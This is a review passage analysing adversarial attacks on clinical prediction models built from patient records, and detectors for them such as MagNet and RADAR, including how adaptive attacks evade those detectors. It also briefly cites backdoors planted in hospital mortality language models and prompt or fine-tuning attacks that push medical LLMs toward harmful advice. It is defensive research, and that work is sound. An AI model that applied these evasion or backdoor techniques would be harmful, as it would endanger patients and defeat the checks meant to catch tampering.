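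They measured success mainly by the concordance index, or c-index. It considers pairs of patients for whom the data show who had the event first, and gives the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Random predictions score about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking scores 0. The results were as follows, with the last two columns limited to patients with an observed injury:

| Target model | All patients, no attack | All patients, random changes | All patients, SurvAttack | Observed injuries, no attack | Observed injuries, SurvAttack |
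|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The paper reports a "63.56% reduction" in DeepSurv's c-index. This is roughly the drop in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 92%.

A c-index near 0 means that the model's ranking of patients is almost completely reversed. If an attack only destroyed the information in the records, the index would settle around 0.5. To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to know the correct one, so the algorithm uses each patient's true outcome. It lowers the predicted time for censored patients and arranges the others in the wrong order. The attack is therefore black-box with respect to the model, but it assumes a great deal of knowledge about the patients. *SurvAttack* suggests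 that an attacker might get the correct order from a doctor's judgement or an earlier analysis.

The last two columns also show that the attack is less uniform than the overall result suggests. CoxCC and DeepSurv kept a c-index above 0.4 among patients with an observed injury. Most of the drop in their overall c-index must have come from pairs with one censored patient, where the attack only has to push the predictions for two groups in opposite directions.

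The plausibility rules could also make the attack stronger. With the similarity limit enforced, the c-index for N-MTLR fell to 0.06 when the researchers considered similarity in ranking changes, but only to 0.30 when they ranked changes by their effect on the prediction alone. An attack that ranks by effect alone can reach the limit after a few conspicuous changes, while one that chooses less conspicuous changes can make more of them.

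Over half of the changes fell in the last of the five visits, which received 63% of the additions. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues conclude that this visit matters most to the models, but it may also have received more changes because it contains more codes. In their example patient, the last visit held 34 of the 44 codes (77%) but received only seven of the 11 changes (64%). Separating these explanations would require comparing the number of changes in each visit with its number of codes.

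### Pretrained transformers and language models

The target models in these experiments each made one kind of prediction. Newer models first learn general patterns from many patients' histories, each of which they process as a sequence of tokens, the units that language models use for text. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes how one of them, ETHOS, represents the records in MIMIC-IV. ETHOS splits diagnosis and drug codes into several tokens that follow the classification's hierarchy. It replaces each measurement with a token for its decile, so all values in the same tenth of the distribution become the same token. Other tokens mark the time between events. The median training patient has 337 tokens.

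This representation changes what counts as a small perturbation. If the boundary between two glucose deciles is 112 mg/dL, raising a reading from 105 to 111 has no effect on the input, but raising it from 111 to 113 changes the token. A substitute diagnosis from the same category probably shares its first tokens with the original and differs only in the later ones. It is not known whether this makes ETHOS harder to fool. The audit examines whether such models memorise patients' data, and the preprints of 2025 and 2026 include no adversarial test of a transformer pretrained on coded records.

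Researchers have more often tested language models that read records as text, but mostly by changing something other than a few well-chosen entries. *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) gives a pretrained language model both structured data and doctors' notes. The researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 20% of the structured data and left the notes intact, and their model outperformed the alternatives at every level. This is useful evidence about ordinary errors but not about attacks, because an attacker chooses which entries to change. In the MedAttacker experiments, chosen substitutions against HiTANet succeeded at least 14 times as often as random ones.

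Random sampling also limits a test in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), which concerns models that identify how events in a patient's history relate to each other. For each of 20 or 30 examples, the researchers generated 100 variants with one or two small edits, such as a synonym, an abbreviation or a character that a scanner might misread. They then calculated a lower bound on the share of such edits that leave the answer unchanged. If all 100 variants give the same answer and the test uses a significance level $\alpha$ of 0.05, the bound is

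$$(\alpha/2)^{1/100} = 0.025^{0.01} \approx 0.964.$$

Up to 3.6% of the possible edits could therefore still change the answer, even after a perfect result. This is a small risk if errors occur at random, but an attacker needs to find only one edit that works.

In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) altered the questions rather than the records. They asked language models to query MIMIC-IV and paired each answerable question with one that could not be answered from the database. For example, they asked for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L, when the patient had received no insulin after that result. One incorrect answer gave a dose from an hour before the potassium test. Across seven proprietary and large open-weight models, the average success rate was 62.2% on answerable questions and 37.9% on unanswerable ones. A model that misses this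 kind of mismatch might also miss a false entry in the record, but the experiment did not test that.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks that alter a model's instructions or its training. Using 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III, the researchers tried to make three OpenAI models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and recommend unnecessary tests. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, which plants a backdoor in language models that predict death in hospital. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) cites Omar and colleagues (2025), who report that language models for clinical decision support are highly vulnerable to "adversarial hallucination attacks", which try to make a model produce false information.

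## Detectors built for images and tables, and what they assume

In 2017 and 2018, researchers published four detectors for image classifiers that represent the main ways of looking for an attack. These detectors rely on properties that images have and patient records may lack. An image model receives the same number of pixels every time, all pixels share one brightness scale, and none is missing.

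### Training a network on attacked images

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, treated detection as a second classification problem. They trained an image classifier as usual and then attacked every training image, which gave them equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Next they froze the classifier and attached a small detector network to one of its intermediate layers. The detector outputs a probability $p$ that the image has been attacked. For each clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x_{adv}$, training minimises

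$$-\log\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr) - \log p(x_{adv}).$$

This sum is 1.39 if the detector outputs 0.5 for both images, and 0.21 if it outputs 0.1 for the clean image and 0.9 for the attacked one.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Half of the test images were attacked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could not see the changes to the images.

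Performance depended on which attacks the detector was trained on. A detector trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones from the same attack, but training on small perturbations worked fairly well for detecting large ones. On larger photographs, one detector did no better than chance against the very attack it was trained on. Another, trained on a version of that attack that allowed changes three times as large, recognised the smaller changes with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable even though training on them had failed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a similar detector that was trained on an attack that shifts every pixel and missed one that changes selected pixels. The second kind of attack is closer to the sparse attacks on patient records.

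This design needs attacked examples, but nobody has a collection of real attacks on health records. Researchers would have to simulate them, and the detector might learn patterns specific to one attack algorithm. The attack by Sun and colleagues, for example, mostly changes the last hours before a prediction. A detector trained on it could learn to check only those hours and miss a false diagnosis added to an earlier visit.

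Varying input length is another difficulty. An intermediate layer of an image classifier has the same size for every image, but a recurrent model produces one vector per visit, and some patients have three visits while others have 54. The detector could use only the final vector, but the effect of a change to an early visit may have faded by then.

### Density and uncertainty

Random arrangements of pixels almost never look like a photograph, so real images occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that attacks push an image out of this region, which is known as the data manifold. Their first score measures how crowded the image's surroundings are. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and let $X_t$ be the training images that belong to the class the model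 predicts for $x$. The kernel density is

$$K(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

A training image at distance $\sigma$ from the input adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001, so the sum depends almost entirely on close neighbours. A low density means few training images of the predicted class resemble the input.

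The other score uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout on after training and ran each image through the network 50 times. For one output with values $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{50}$, the uncertainty is the variance

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_i \hat y_i^2-\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_i \hat y_i\right)^2.$$

If half the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If half give 0.52 and half give 0.48, it is only 0.0004, although the average is 0.5 in both cases.

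The uncertainty and density scores catch different attacks. One attack kept altering images well after the classifier's answer had changed. On CIFAR-10 it raised the uncertainty of only 4% of images, because the model had become confident in the wrong answer, but it lowered the density of 98.8%. A logistic regression that combined both scores reached an AUC of 0.93 on handwritten digits, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs of house numbers. The images that had not been attacked included some with random noise of the same size as the attacks' changes, so the detector also had to tell attacks from ordinary errors. Neither score needs attacked examples, but Feinman and colleagues used such examples to train the logistic regression.

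They tested only image networks and left recurrent ones to future work. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies dropout uncertainty to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers have also tried kernel density on patient records.

Kernel density assumes that distance in the hidden layer reflects meaningful similarity. Images of the digit 7 look much alike, but the class "died in hospital" can include patients with sepsis, strokes and liver failure. Sun and colleagues' dataset contains only 4,153 deaths, so a patient with a rare disease may have few close neighbours. A low density could then indicate an unusual patient as easily as a false record.

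### Distance to the average of each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compared an input with the overall shape of each class instead of with individual neighbours. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of the hidden features for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how the features vary together. With $f(x)$ for the features of the input, the score is

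$$M(x)=\max_c \; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr).$$

The score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a strongly negative score is suspicious. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20. The second point is suspicious because the features normally rise and fall together, as systolic and diastolic blood pressure tend to do.

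Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring an image, they shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that improves the image's score, which helps separate normal inputs from abnormal ones. They also calculate the score at several layers and combine the results using weights learned from clean and attacked images.

The comparison below gives each detector's AUC for one network trained on CIFAR-10, both when the detector was trained on the same attack it faced and when it was trained only on a simple one-step attack. The kernel density detector also used the model's highest class probability instead of dropout uncertainty.

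| Attack in the test | Kernel density, same attack | Kernel density, one-step attack | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.16 means the detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. The Mahalanobis detector did better throughout, but its AUC against DeepFool, which moves inputs toward the nearest class boundary, also fell when the detector had not been trained on that attack.

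The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the units of the features because the covariance matrix includes their spread. The shift applied before scoring doesn't adjust for units, so it assumes that all features have comparable ones. It makes sense to add 0.01 to every pixel, but not to the entry that records an asthma diagnosis.

Lee and colleagues also average each feature over all positions in the image. Averaging over the hours in a patient's record would let the detector handle records of any length, but it would lose the timing of a change. The detector also uses the same covariance matrix for every class, so if patients who die differ from each other more than survivors do, it would raise more false alarms for them.

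### Rebuilding the input

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained their detector without any attacked images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal data and rebuild it. The reconstruction error is

$$E(x)=\|x-ae(x)\|_p,$$

where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $p$ is 1 or 2. An autoencoder trained on clean images should rebuild similar images well and unusual ones badly. The defender chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, and uses clean images to find the threshold that meets it.

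An attack that changes very little may have a small reconstruction error. MagNet therefore also compares the classifier's prediction for the original image, $P=f(x)$, with its prediction for the rebuilt one, $Q=f(ae(x))$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$JSD(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

which is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they diverge.

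When a model is very confident, its probabilities for the original and rebuilt images can be nearly equal even if its raw scores differ. Suppose a two-class model's raw scores are 10 and 0 for the original image and 6 and 0 for the rebuilt one. The leading class then has probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.998. Meng and Chen divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before calculating probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.65, which makes the difference easier to see.

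If an image passes these tests, MagNet sends the rebuilt version to the classifier, because rebuilding can remove the effect of a small perturbation. The published success rates include both attacks that MagNet flags and attacks that the classifier still labels correctly, so they are not detection rates. On handwritten digits, they were above 99% for nine of ten attacks and 92% for the tenth, which minimises the number of changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 76% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet is weak against attacks based on the L1 norm, which Sun and colleagues use.

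Wang and colleagues later adapted this design to patient time series. Reconstruction error assumes complete data, but an hourly grid contains long runs of repeated imputed values. These values are easy to reconstruct, so a patient with frequent real measurements could have a higher error than one with few. Staff usually measure the sickest patients more often, so those patients might cause more false alarms.

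Coded records present a different problem because they are mostly zeros. The average patient in the RETAIN data has about 164 ones in 33,210 positions, so an autoencoder that rebuilt every record as empty would be right in 99.5% of positions. Its L2 error for this patient would be $\sqrt{164}$, or 12.8, and five added codes would raise it only to 13.0. Ordinary differences between patients in the number of codes would hide such a small increase.

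### Why attacks on medical images were easy to detect

Medical data does not always make detection harder. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested detectors on eye photographs, chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. They ran four white-box attacks against a classifier for each type of image. One detector used kernel density. Another used a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on the classifier's hidden features. A third used local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. The ranges of AUC over the four attacks were:

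| Images | Kernel density | Random forest | Local intrinsic dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78–0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.65–0.96 |

On everyday photographs, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality often have an AUC below 0.80 against some of these attacks. Detectors trained on one attack also recognised the other three almost perfectly. The skin-lesion results are less certain because the test set had only 107 images.

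Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the classifier represents medical images. Its hidden features for these images are simple and usually respond to a small region, such as a lesion. The attacks alter pixels across the whole image, which activates normally inactive features and shifts the classifier's focus to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Everyday photographs already activate many features, so the same disturbance is less obvious.

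This explanation may not apply to patient records. The image attacks could change all 150,528 values, while a typical attack by Sun and colleagues changes about 27 of a record's 912 entries, chosen because they affect the prediction. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attack focused on diseased regions might be harder to detect. Their attacks also targeted only the classifier and did not try to evade the detectors.

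### Rules and outliers in tables

A table with one row per patient allows checks that images do not, because its columns have known meanings. Some of these checks are validity rules. For example, diastolic pressure can't exceed systolic pressure, and body mass index must equal weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 68 kg has an index of 23.5. Changing only the index to 27.0 breaks the rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can also change the weight to 78 kg, which makes the row consistent again. Such rules catch careless edits, but an attacker can get around them by changing more values.

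Outlier tests detect values that are possible but rare. A simple test flags any value more than three standard deviations from its column's mean. If heart rates have a mean of 86 beats per minute and a standard deviation of 18, the upper limit is 140. A change from 86 to 102, which is close to the largest change in the typical attack by Sun and colleagues, would pass easily. Tests that consider several columns together, such as the Mahalanobis distance, can also find unusual combinations of ordinary values.

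To use these checks on a longitudinal record, one has to flatten it into a single row. A common way is to keep only summaries, such as the mean, minimum and maximum. Here are three invented patients' heart rates:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 88 | 92 | 97 | 104 | 95.25 | 88 | 104 |
| Patient B | 104 | 97 | 92 | 88 | 95.25 | 88 | 104 |
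| Patient C | 97 | 88 | 92 | 104 | 95.25 | 88 | 104 |

Patient A's heart rate is rising and Patient B's is falling, but their summaries are identical. Adding the last value as a column would separate A from B, but not A from C. A detector that receives only summaries can't detect a change that doesn't alter those summaries.

Flattening also hides the order of diagnoses and treatments. A row may show that a patient has diabetes and takes metformin, but not that the prescription came two years before the diagnosis. That order would be a weak sign of a false entry.

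The alternative is to give every hour its own column, so that 19 variables over 48 hours become 912 columns. This keeps all the values, but most table methods ignore the order of the columns, and therefore the order of the hours. A heart rate of 70, 135 and 70 in consecutive hours would pass a test that checks each column separately. The rows also need a fixed length, so shorter records have to be padded with placeholders, as in the data of Sun and colleagues.

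### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results above come from attacks that ignored the detector. Metzen and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which increases the combined quantity

$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{cls}+\sigma\,J_{det}.$$

Here $J_{cls}$ is the classifier's error, $J_{det}$ is the detector's error in recognising the attack, and $\sigma$ sets their relative importance. When $\sigma$ was 0.3 or 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance and the classifier's fell below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector against this attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70% for every value of $\sigma$ they tried.

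Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, including Metzen's and Feinman's, and evaded all ten with attacks designed for each one. Six were much less effective than their creators believed, even against attacks that ignored the detector. On handwritten digits, one detector caught 98% of such attacks. Attacks that took it into account succeeded every time, and their average perturbation (in the L2 norm) was only slightly larger, at 2.31 instead of 2.05.

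MagNet had the same weakness. When Meng and Chen targeted a known autoencoder that MagNet used to rebuild images, almost every attack succeeded. Choosing at random from eight autoencoders raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked images to about 81%. Each attack targeted only one autoencoder, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker tried to fool all eight.

Researchers still study detector networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one that learns how a classifier's hidden units normally respond to natural images, without training on attacks. The survey reports strong results in black-box and gray-box tests, where the attacker lacks full knowledge of the system. Those conditions are easier for the detector than the ones under which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors.

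In 2022, Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason for caution by proving that a detector that withstands every attack within distance $\varepsilon$ can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack within $\varepsilon/2$. A detector withstands an attack if it flags the altered input or the model still classifies that input correctly. Given an input, the new classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, then returns the model's answer for that input.

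Suppose $z$ is an attacked version of a clean input $x$ and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If the detector accepts $x$, the search will find an acceptable input, because $x$ itself is in range. Any other accepted input it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and so within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and by assumption the model classifies it correctly. A detector that caught all attacks would therefore give us a robust classifier, which researchers have found very difficult to build. The proof does not rule out a detector that works only against particular attacks.

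Searching all the slightly altered versions of an image would take far too long, but the search might be feasible for coded records. A patient with 85 codes and ten possible substitutes for each has only 357,851 versions with up to two substitutions, including the original. If substitutions are reversible and a detector can withstand any four of them, a computer could use it to build a classifier that withstands any two by searching all these versions.

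## RADAR, a detector that reconstructs the patient's time series

In 2020, Wang and colleagues presented RADAR at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, as the first defence against adversarial examples for temporal patient records. The name stands for "Recurrent Autoencoder based Detector for Adversarial examples". RADAR adapts MagNet, an image detector that rebuilds each input and flags those it rebuilds badly. They chose MagNet because it trains on clean data alone, works with any trained classifier and doesn't rely on special properties of images.

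RADAR was built on the expectation that patient records would be harder to protect than images. A patient's values depend on each other across hours as well as across measurements, so RADAR uses an autoencoder that processes the record as a sequence. It also treats records as too sparse and high-dimensional for ordinary distances to show whether two patients are alike, so it adds a test that uses the classifier's uncertainty instead.

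### The autoencoder

The encoder processes the record twice, once from hour 1 to hour 48 and once in reverse, so its output for hour 20 can reflect both hour 19 and hour 21. Each direction has two stacked LSTM layers, with 32 and 64 units. Two small layers then condense the result into vectors of 16 and 32 numbers, which set the decoder's starting state. The decoder is another pair of stacked LSTMs.

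With only these vectors, the decoder would have to rebuild 912 values from 48 numbers. Wang and colleagues were concerned that this would lose too much information from long stays, so they added attention. For each hour $t$ that it rebuilds, the decoder also receives a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs $h_j$ for all hours,

$$\text{context}_t=\sum_j a_{tj}\,h_j .$$

The weights $a_{tj}$ come from training and determine which parts of the stay matter for rebuilding hour $t$. The whole network trains on clean records to minimise

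$$\|x-x'\|_2+L_{reg}(\theta),$$

where $x'$ is the rebuilt record and $L_{reg}$ is an L1 penalty on the network's own parameters $\theta$.

An autoencoder is useful for detection only if it reconstructs normal data well and altered data badly. Wang and colleagues claim that the extra information from attention improves the network's reconstruction, which "guarantees a higher detectability". That doesn't follow, because a network that copied its input perfectly would have no reconstruction error on either clean or attacked records. Autoencoders usually reconstruct altered data badly because they compress their input, and attention gives the decoder a way around that compression. If attention draws on the encoder's upper layers in both directions, the decoder has access to 128 numbers for each hour, compared with 19 in the record itself. RADAR might detect attacks better without attention,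 but the experiments did not include that version.

### Three tests

Let $P$ be the classifier's probabilities of survival and death for the record it receives, and $Q$ its probabilities for the rebuilt version. RADAR calculates three scores:

$$E=\|x-x'\|_p,\qquad D=JSD(P\,\|\,Q),\qquad H=-\sum_i Q_i\log Q_i .$$

The reconstruction error $E$ uses the L1 or L-infinity norm. The prediction divergence $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that MagNet also uses. RADAR adds $H$, the entropy of the prediction for the rebuilt record. With two classes, the entropy is 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69, its maximum, when both are 0.5. RADAR flags a record if any of the three scores exceeds its threshold.

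The entropy test relies on rebuilding to undo part of an attack. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death is 0.10 and an attacker raises it to 0.60. The autoencoder pulls the record back towards normal data, and the predicted risk falls to 0.45. The prediction is now close to even, with an entropy of 0.69. However, an untouched record of a patient whose risk really is 0.45 would produce the same score. The test can't distinguish a partly undone attack from an uncertain prognosis because it doesn't compare the record with its rebuilt version.

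A sparse perturbation is easy to miss with reconstruction error alone. If the autoencoder is off by an average of 0.02 on each of the 912 entries, a clean record has an L1 error of 18.2. In the experiments, the 2018 attack needed a perturbation with an L1 norm of about 0.8 to flip a prediction, which could raise the error to 19.1 at most. Ordinary differences between patients could easily be larger than this increase. The L-infinity norm doesn't add up the small errors, but a clean record would also score high if it had one sudden change that the autoencoder smoothed over.

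### The data and the attacks

Wang and colleagues tested RADAR on the MIMIC-III records that Sun and colleagues had prepared, with 19 variables at 48 hourly positions. They say they used the processed data directly, but they count 3,177 deaths and 30,344 survivors, which is 4,038 fewer records than in Sun and colleagues' 2018 paper. They don't explain the difference.

The dataset only mildly tests the problems that sparse and high-dimensional data cause. Imputation and padding had already filled every gap, and 912 values per input is not many for an image model. MagNet's tests used handwritten digits with 784 pixels and colour photographs with 3,072 values.

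The target was an LSTM with the same layer sizes as the 2018 model. Its AUC was 0.812, compared with 0.909 for the earlier model. It correctly predicted 70% of the deaths, and 54% of its predictions of death were correct. Its accuracy was 89.4%, slightly lower than the 90.5% that predicting survival for every patient would give.

Wang and colleagues used the 2018 attack, which penalises the L1 norm, and a variant that penalises the L-infinity norm. They also designed an enhanced version of each, intended to make the altered records follow the same distribution as clean ones. The table below shows the average distances when the attacks stopped as soon as the prediction flipped. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the attacked records as a group with the clean ones.

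| Attack | L1 | L-infinity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty on size | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| L1 penalty (the 2018 attack) | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| L-infinity penalty | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| Enhanced, L1 penalty | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| Enhanced, L-infinity penalty | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

Both enhanced attacks made smaller changes than the originals, but only one produced records closer to the clean distribution. With the L1 penalty, the KL divergence rose from 0.736 to 0.811.

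The formula suggests why. The enhanced attack adds a reward proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\|x-x_{adv}\|_2^2\right),$$

which depends only on the distance between a patient's altered record and the same patient's original. It contains no information about what other patients' records look like, so it is really another penalty on the size of the perturbation.

The enhanced attacks succeeded more often than the originals at each perturbation size, and RADAR detected fewer of them. But they are not adaptive attacks, because their objective includes neither RADAR's autoencoder nor its three tests. Carlini and Wagner had already shown that image detectors can perform much worse against attacks designed to evade them.

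As in 2018, most of the changes were in the last hours of the record, and predictions of death were harder to flip than predictions of survival. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to class imbalance, arguing that a model trained on few deaths is confident when it predicts one. Sun and colleagues' model showed the same difference after training on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, so class imbalance can't fully explain it.

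### What RADAR caught

RADAR detected more than 90% of adversarial examples, and its detection rate rose with the size of the perturbation. In these tests, the attacks continued after the prediction flipped, until the perturbation passed a bound of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 or 1.5.

Wang and colleagues don't name the norm behind these bounds, but it is probably L1. Every value is scaled to between 0 and 1, so no single entry could change by 1.5 and stay in range. The enhanced L1 attack needed an average L1 norm of 0.524 to flip a prediction, so a bound of 1.5 allows almost three times as much change as a typical attacker would need. The detection rate at that bound therefore overstates how often RADAR would catch an attacker who stops as soon as the prediction flips. At a bound of 0.5, many of the altered records may not flip the prediction, so they pose less of a threat.

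RADAR clearly outperformed MagNet, and prediction entropy accounted for most of the detections. The MagNet baseline used the reconstruction error and prediction divergence tests but not the entropy test, so the comparison shows that entropy helped. It doesn't show whether the recurrent autoencoder, chosen mainly to capture temporal dependence, also helped. The paper doesn't compare it with an autoencoder that ignores the order of the hours, so the importance of temporal dependence for detection remains unknown.

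The entropy test may succeed partly because of how the attacks work. At their usual setting, there is no benefit to moving a record far past the decision boundary, so many altered records probably stay near it, where entropy is high.

### False alarms and flipped labels

Wang and colleagues suggest letting 95% of clean records pass each test, but for their experiments they report a single 95% pass rate, which may apply to all three tests together. Across 33,521 clean records, there could therefore be from about 1,680 to 5,030 false alarms. The higher figure exceeds the number of patients in the dataset who died.

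*IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark on tampering with medical sensor data, avoids this ambiguity. It chooses each threshold on clean validation data to meet a target false-alarm rate, then applies that threshold unchanged to separate test data and reports the actual false-alarm rate there.

RADAR's effect on the classifier's accuracy needs even more caution. The general design sends the rebuilt version of a flagged record to the classifier, but in the experiments with the detector, Wang and colleagues instead reversed the prediction for every flagged record, switching between death and survival. If an attack has turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, reversing it always restores the right answer. For a set of successfully attacked records, the corrected accuracy therefore equals the detection rate, which is how it could exceed the accuracy on clean records.

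The reported gain in accuracy also varies. It is more than 90% in the abstract and almost 90% in the conclusion. In the results section, classifying the rebuilt records gives a gain of more than 10%, and adding the detector gives more than 60% on top of that. The 10% figure is a better guide to what rebuilding alone can do. Reversing the prediction works only with two classes, so it would not help a model that chooses among ten diagnoses.

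Reversing predictions could also harm patients whose records nobody has altered. If the classifier correctly predicts that such a patient will die and RADAR flags the record, the prediction changes to survival. An attacker could also exploit the rule by making a record look suspicious, which would reverse the prediction without fooling the classifier. A hospital would do better to have a person review flagged records.

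Accuracy on clean records still did not fall with RADAR, and sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the clean records it flagged were often ones the classifier had got wrong, because these tend to be outliers or close to the decision boundary. For accuracy to stay the same, at least half of the flagged clean records must have been misclassified. Those records would make up about a quarter of the classifier's errors at a total false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 71% at a rate of 15%. The lower rate seems more plausible, though this is only indirect evidence. At either rate, the accuracy result suggests that RADAR detects doubtful predictions as well as tampering, which a hospital might find useful even if attacks are rare.

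### Attacks that leave the prediction alone

All three tests were designed for attacks that change the predicted outcome. An attacker might instead keep the prediction the same and change the explanation for it. Razmi, Lou and colleagues tested RADAR against such attacks in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records* (2023). They describe their attack as the first of this kind on models of sequential patient records.

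The target was RETAIN. In this model, the contribution of measurement $k$ at hour $j$ to the prediction is

$$\omega_{j,k}=\alpha_j\,W\bigl(\beta_j\odot W_{emb}[:,k]\bigr)\,x_{j,k}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are RETAIN's two kinds of attention weights. The column $W_{emb}[:,k]$ converts the measurement into the model's internal representation, and $W$ converts the result into a score. Apart from a constant, the score for death is the sum of all these contributions. Many different sets of contributions have the same sum. For example, lactate and creatinine could contribute 0.8 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.9, and the total would be 1.0 either way. The predicted risk would be the same, but the first explanation would lead a doctor to check the patient's circulation and the second to check the kidneys.

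Razmi and colleagues trained RETAIN on the same 33,521 records and reached an AUC of 0.92. Their attack looks for a small, sparse perturbation that moves the explanation towards a chosen target, such as another patient's explanation, without changing the predicted class. One measure of success compares the $K$ entries with the largest contributions in each explanation, counting those that match in both position and sign. It divides the altered explanation's matches with the target by its matches with the original. If the altered explanation shares six of its top ten entries with the target and three with the original, the ratio is 2, and any ratio above 1 means the target is the closer match. A second measure does this hour by hour and gives more weight to important hours. The third compares how each variable's contributions are spread over time, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures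 how much mass must be moved, and how far, to make one distribution match another.

RADAR detected 100% of conventional attacks on RETAIN but a much smaller share of the attacks on explanations. The 100% doesn't show an improvement over the 90% from 2020, because the target model was different. Razmi and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate or the size of the conventional perturbations. Li Xiong co-authored both papers, so this is a second test from the same research group rather than an independent replication.

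The following invented example shows why two of RADAR's three tests are of little use here. The predictions are the model's estimated risk of death:

| Record | Prediction for the record | Prediction after rebuilding | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.0002 | 0.23 |
| Attack on the prediction | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.0201 | 0.67 |
| Attack on the explanation | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |

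When an attack changes the model's prediction, reconstructing the record partly reverses that change. The predictions before and after reconstruction then differ, and the second is uncertain. An attack on the explanation leaves the prediction unchanged, so the divergence between the two predictions and the entropy of the second look the same as for an untouched record. Only the reconstruction error can still reveal the attack, and a sparse perturbation may hardly affect that error.

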